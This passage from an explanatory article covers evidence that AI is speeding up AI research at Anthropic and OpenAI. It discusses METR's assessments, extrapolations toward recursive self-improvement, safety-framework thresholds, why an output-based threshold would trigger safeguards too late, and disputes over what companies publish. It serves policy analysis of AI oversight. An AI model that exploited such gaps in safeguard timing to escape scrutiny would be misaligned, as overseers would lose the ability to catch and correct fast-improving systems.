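At twice the historical pace, a 14-point gain takes about six months. With s = 1.5 and d = 1.2, the next gain takes 4.8 months and the one after that 3.8. The times keep shrinking, and all gains after the first would fit into 24 months unless something outside the formula stopped them. With s = 1.1 and d = 1.2, the next two gains take 6.5 and 7.1 months. AI still helps in every round, but progress slows unless the company adds people or computing power. Both cases start from the same doubling, so an evaluator can't use METR's 1.9 to distinguish them and would need to see the slope change again.

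METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would block further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

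Todd's extrapolation relies on the weakest of these measures. The index rose quickly from a very low start, partly through the work that was easiest to hand over to AI, and it doesn't show how long the last fifth will take. Some evidence about that last fifth supports Naam. From January to July, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, and a fully autonomous researcher would have to string together many such tasks. In Epoch's InnovationEval, agents with a large budget still failed to invent a useful training method.

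Naam's side has also made predictions that failed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. AI can also speed up research without doing it autonomously. METR found that most of Anthropic's gain came from AI assisting people, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The low autonomous success rates are therefore good evidence against full automation soon, but not against continued acceleration.

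### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Companies use such measures to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Whether it has depends on questions the measurements don't settle, including whether other causes count towards the doubling and how long the doubling must last. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a company analysis within weeks of where Anthropic stands against the policy. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

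OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it either works as an agent that outperforms human research scientists or speeds up research so that, for several months, a generational improvement in models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

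The High level concerns how much a model helps researchers, and a poll in OpenAI's November report comes close to testing this directly. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, 2026). Nearly unanimous answers to a concrete choice are more informative than someone's guess that they work 12 times faster, though a preference doesn't measure output.

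The fivefold test measures outputs, and the framework describes it as a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm that progress had been five times faster for several months, the models responsible would have been in use that whole time, so a safeguard triggered by this test alone would come too late. Agent success rates and tests such as TasteVal can give earlier warning but produce more false alarms, because a model may do well on research tasks before it speeds up the company's research.

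Companies also apply their own thresholds, and METR has criticised how Anthropic did so. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR later compared the public and private versions of an August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

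### What companies should have to publish

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, conclude that it is unclear how much AI is accelerating AI research. They found no systematic reporting, by AI laboratories or the main chip companies, on three things:

- the share of research that AI has automated
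- the computing power that goes to experiments directed by AI
- how far improvements in models trace back to ideas from AI

OpenAI thinks governments should require AI laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, and says it will keep reporting voluntarily in the meantime. Anthropic wants other companies to publish measures like its own, and plans to give outside evaluators access to the underlying data. Its September figures include a measure of computing power, but not the one Sarma and colleagues ask for. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute that AI directed within that total.

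The dispute is mostly about how much detail to publish. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to say that it is close to doubling its pace and then withhold the best evidence. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to achieve it and so increase the risk. That is a fair reason to hide methods but a weaker one to hide results, because competitors would learn little about how to copy the methods from a monthly success rate or the slope of an index. OpenAI has published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths, as well as rates for different kinds of work.

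Ideas are the hardest of RAND's three items to report, because researchers may not agree on who came up with an idea. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own, but it only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.
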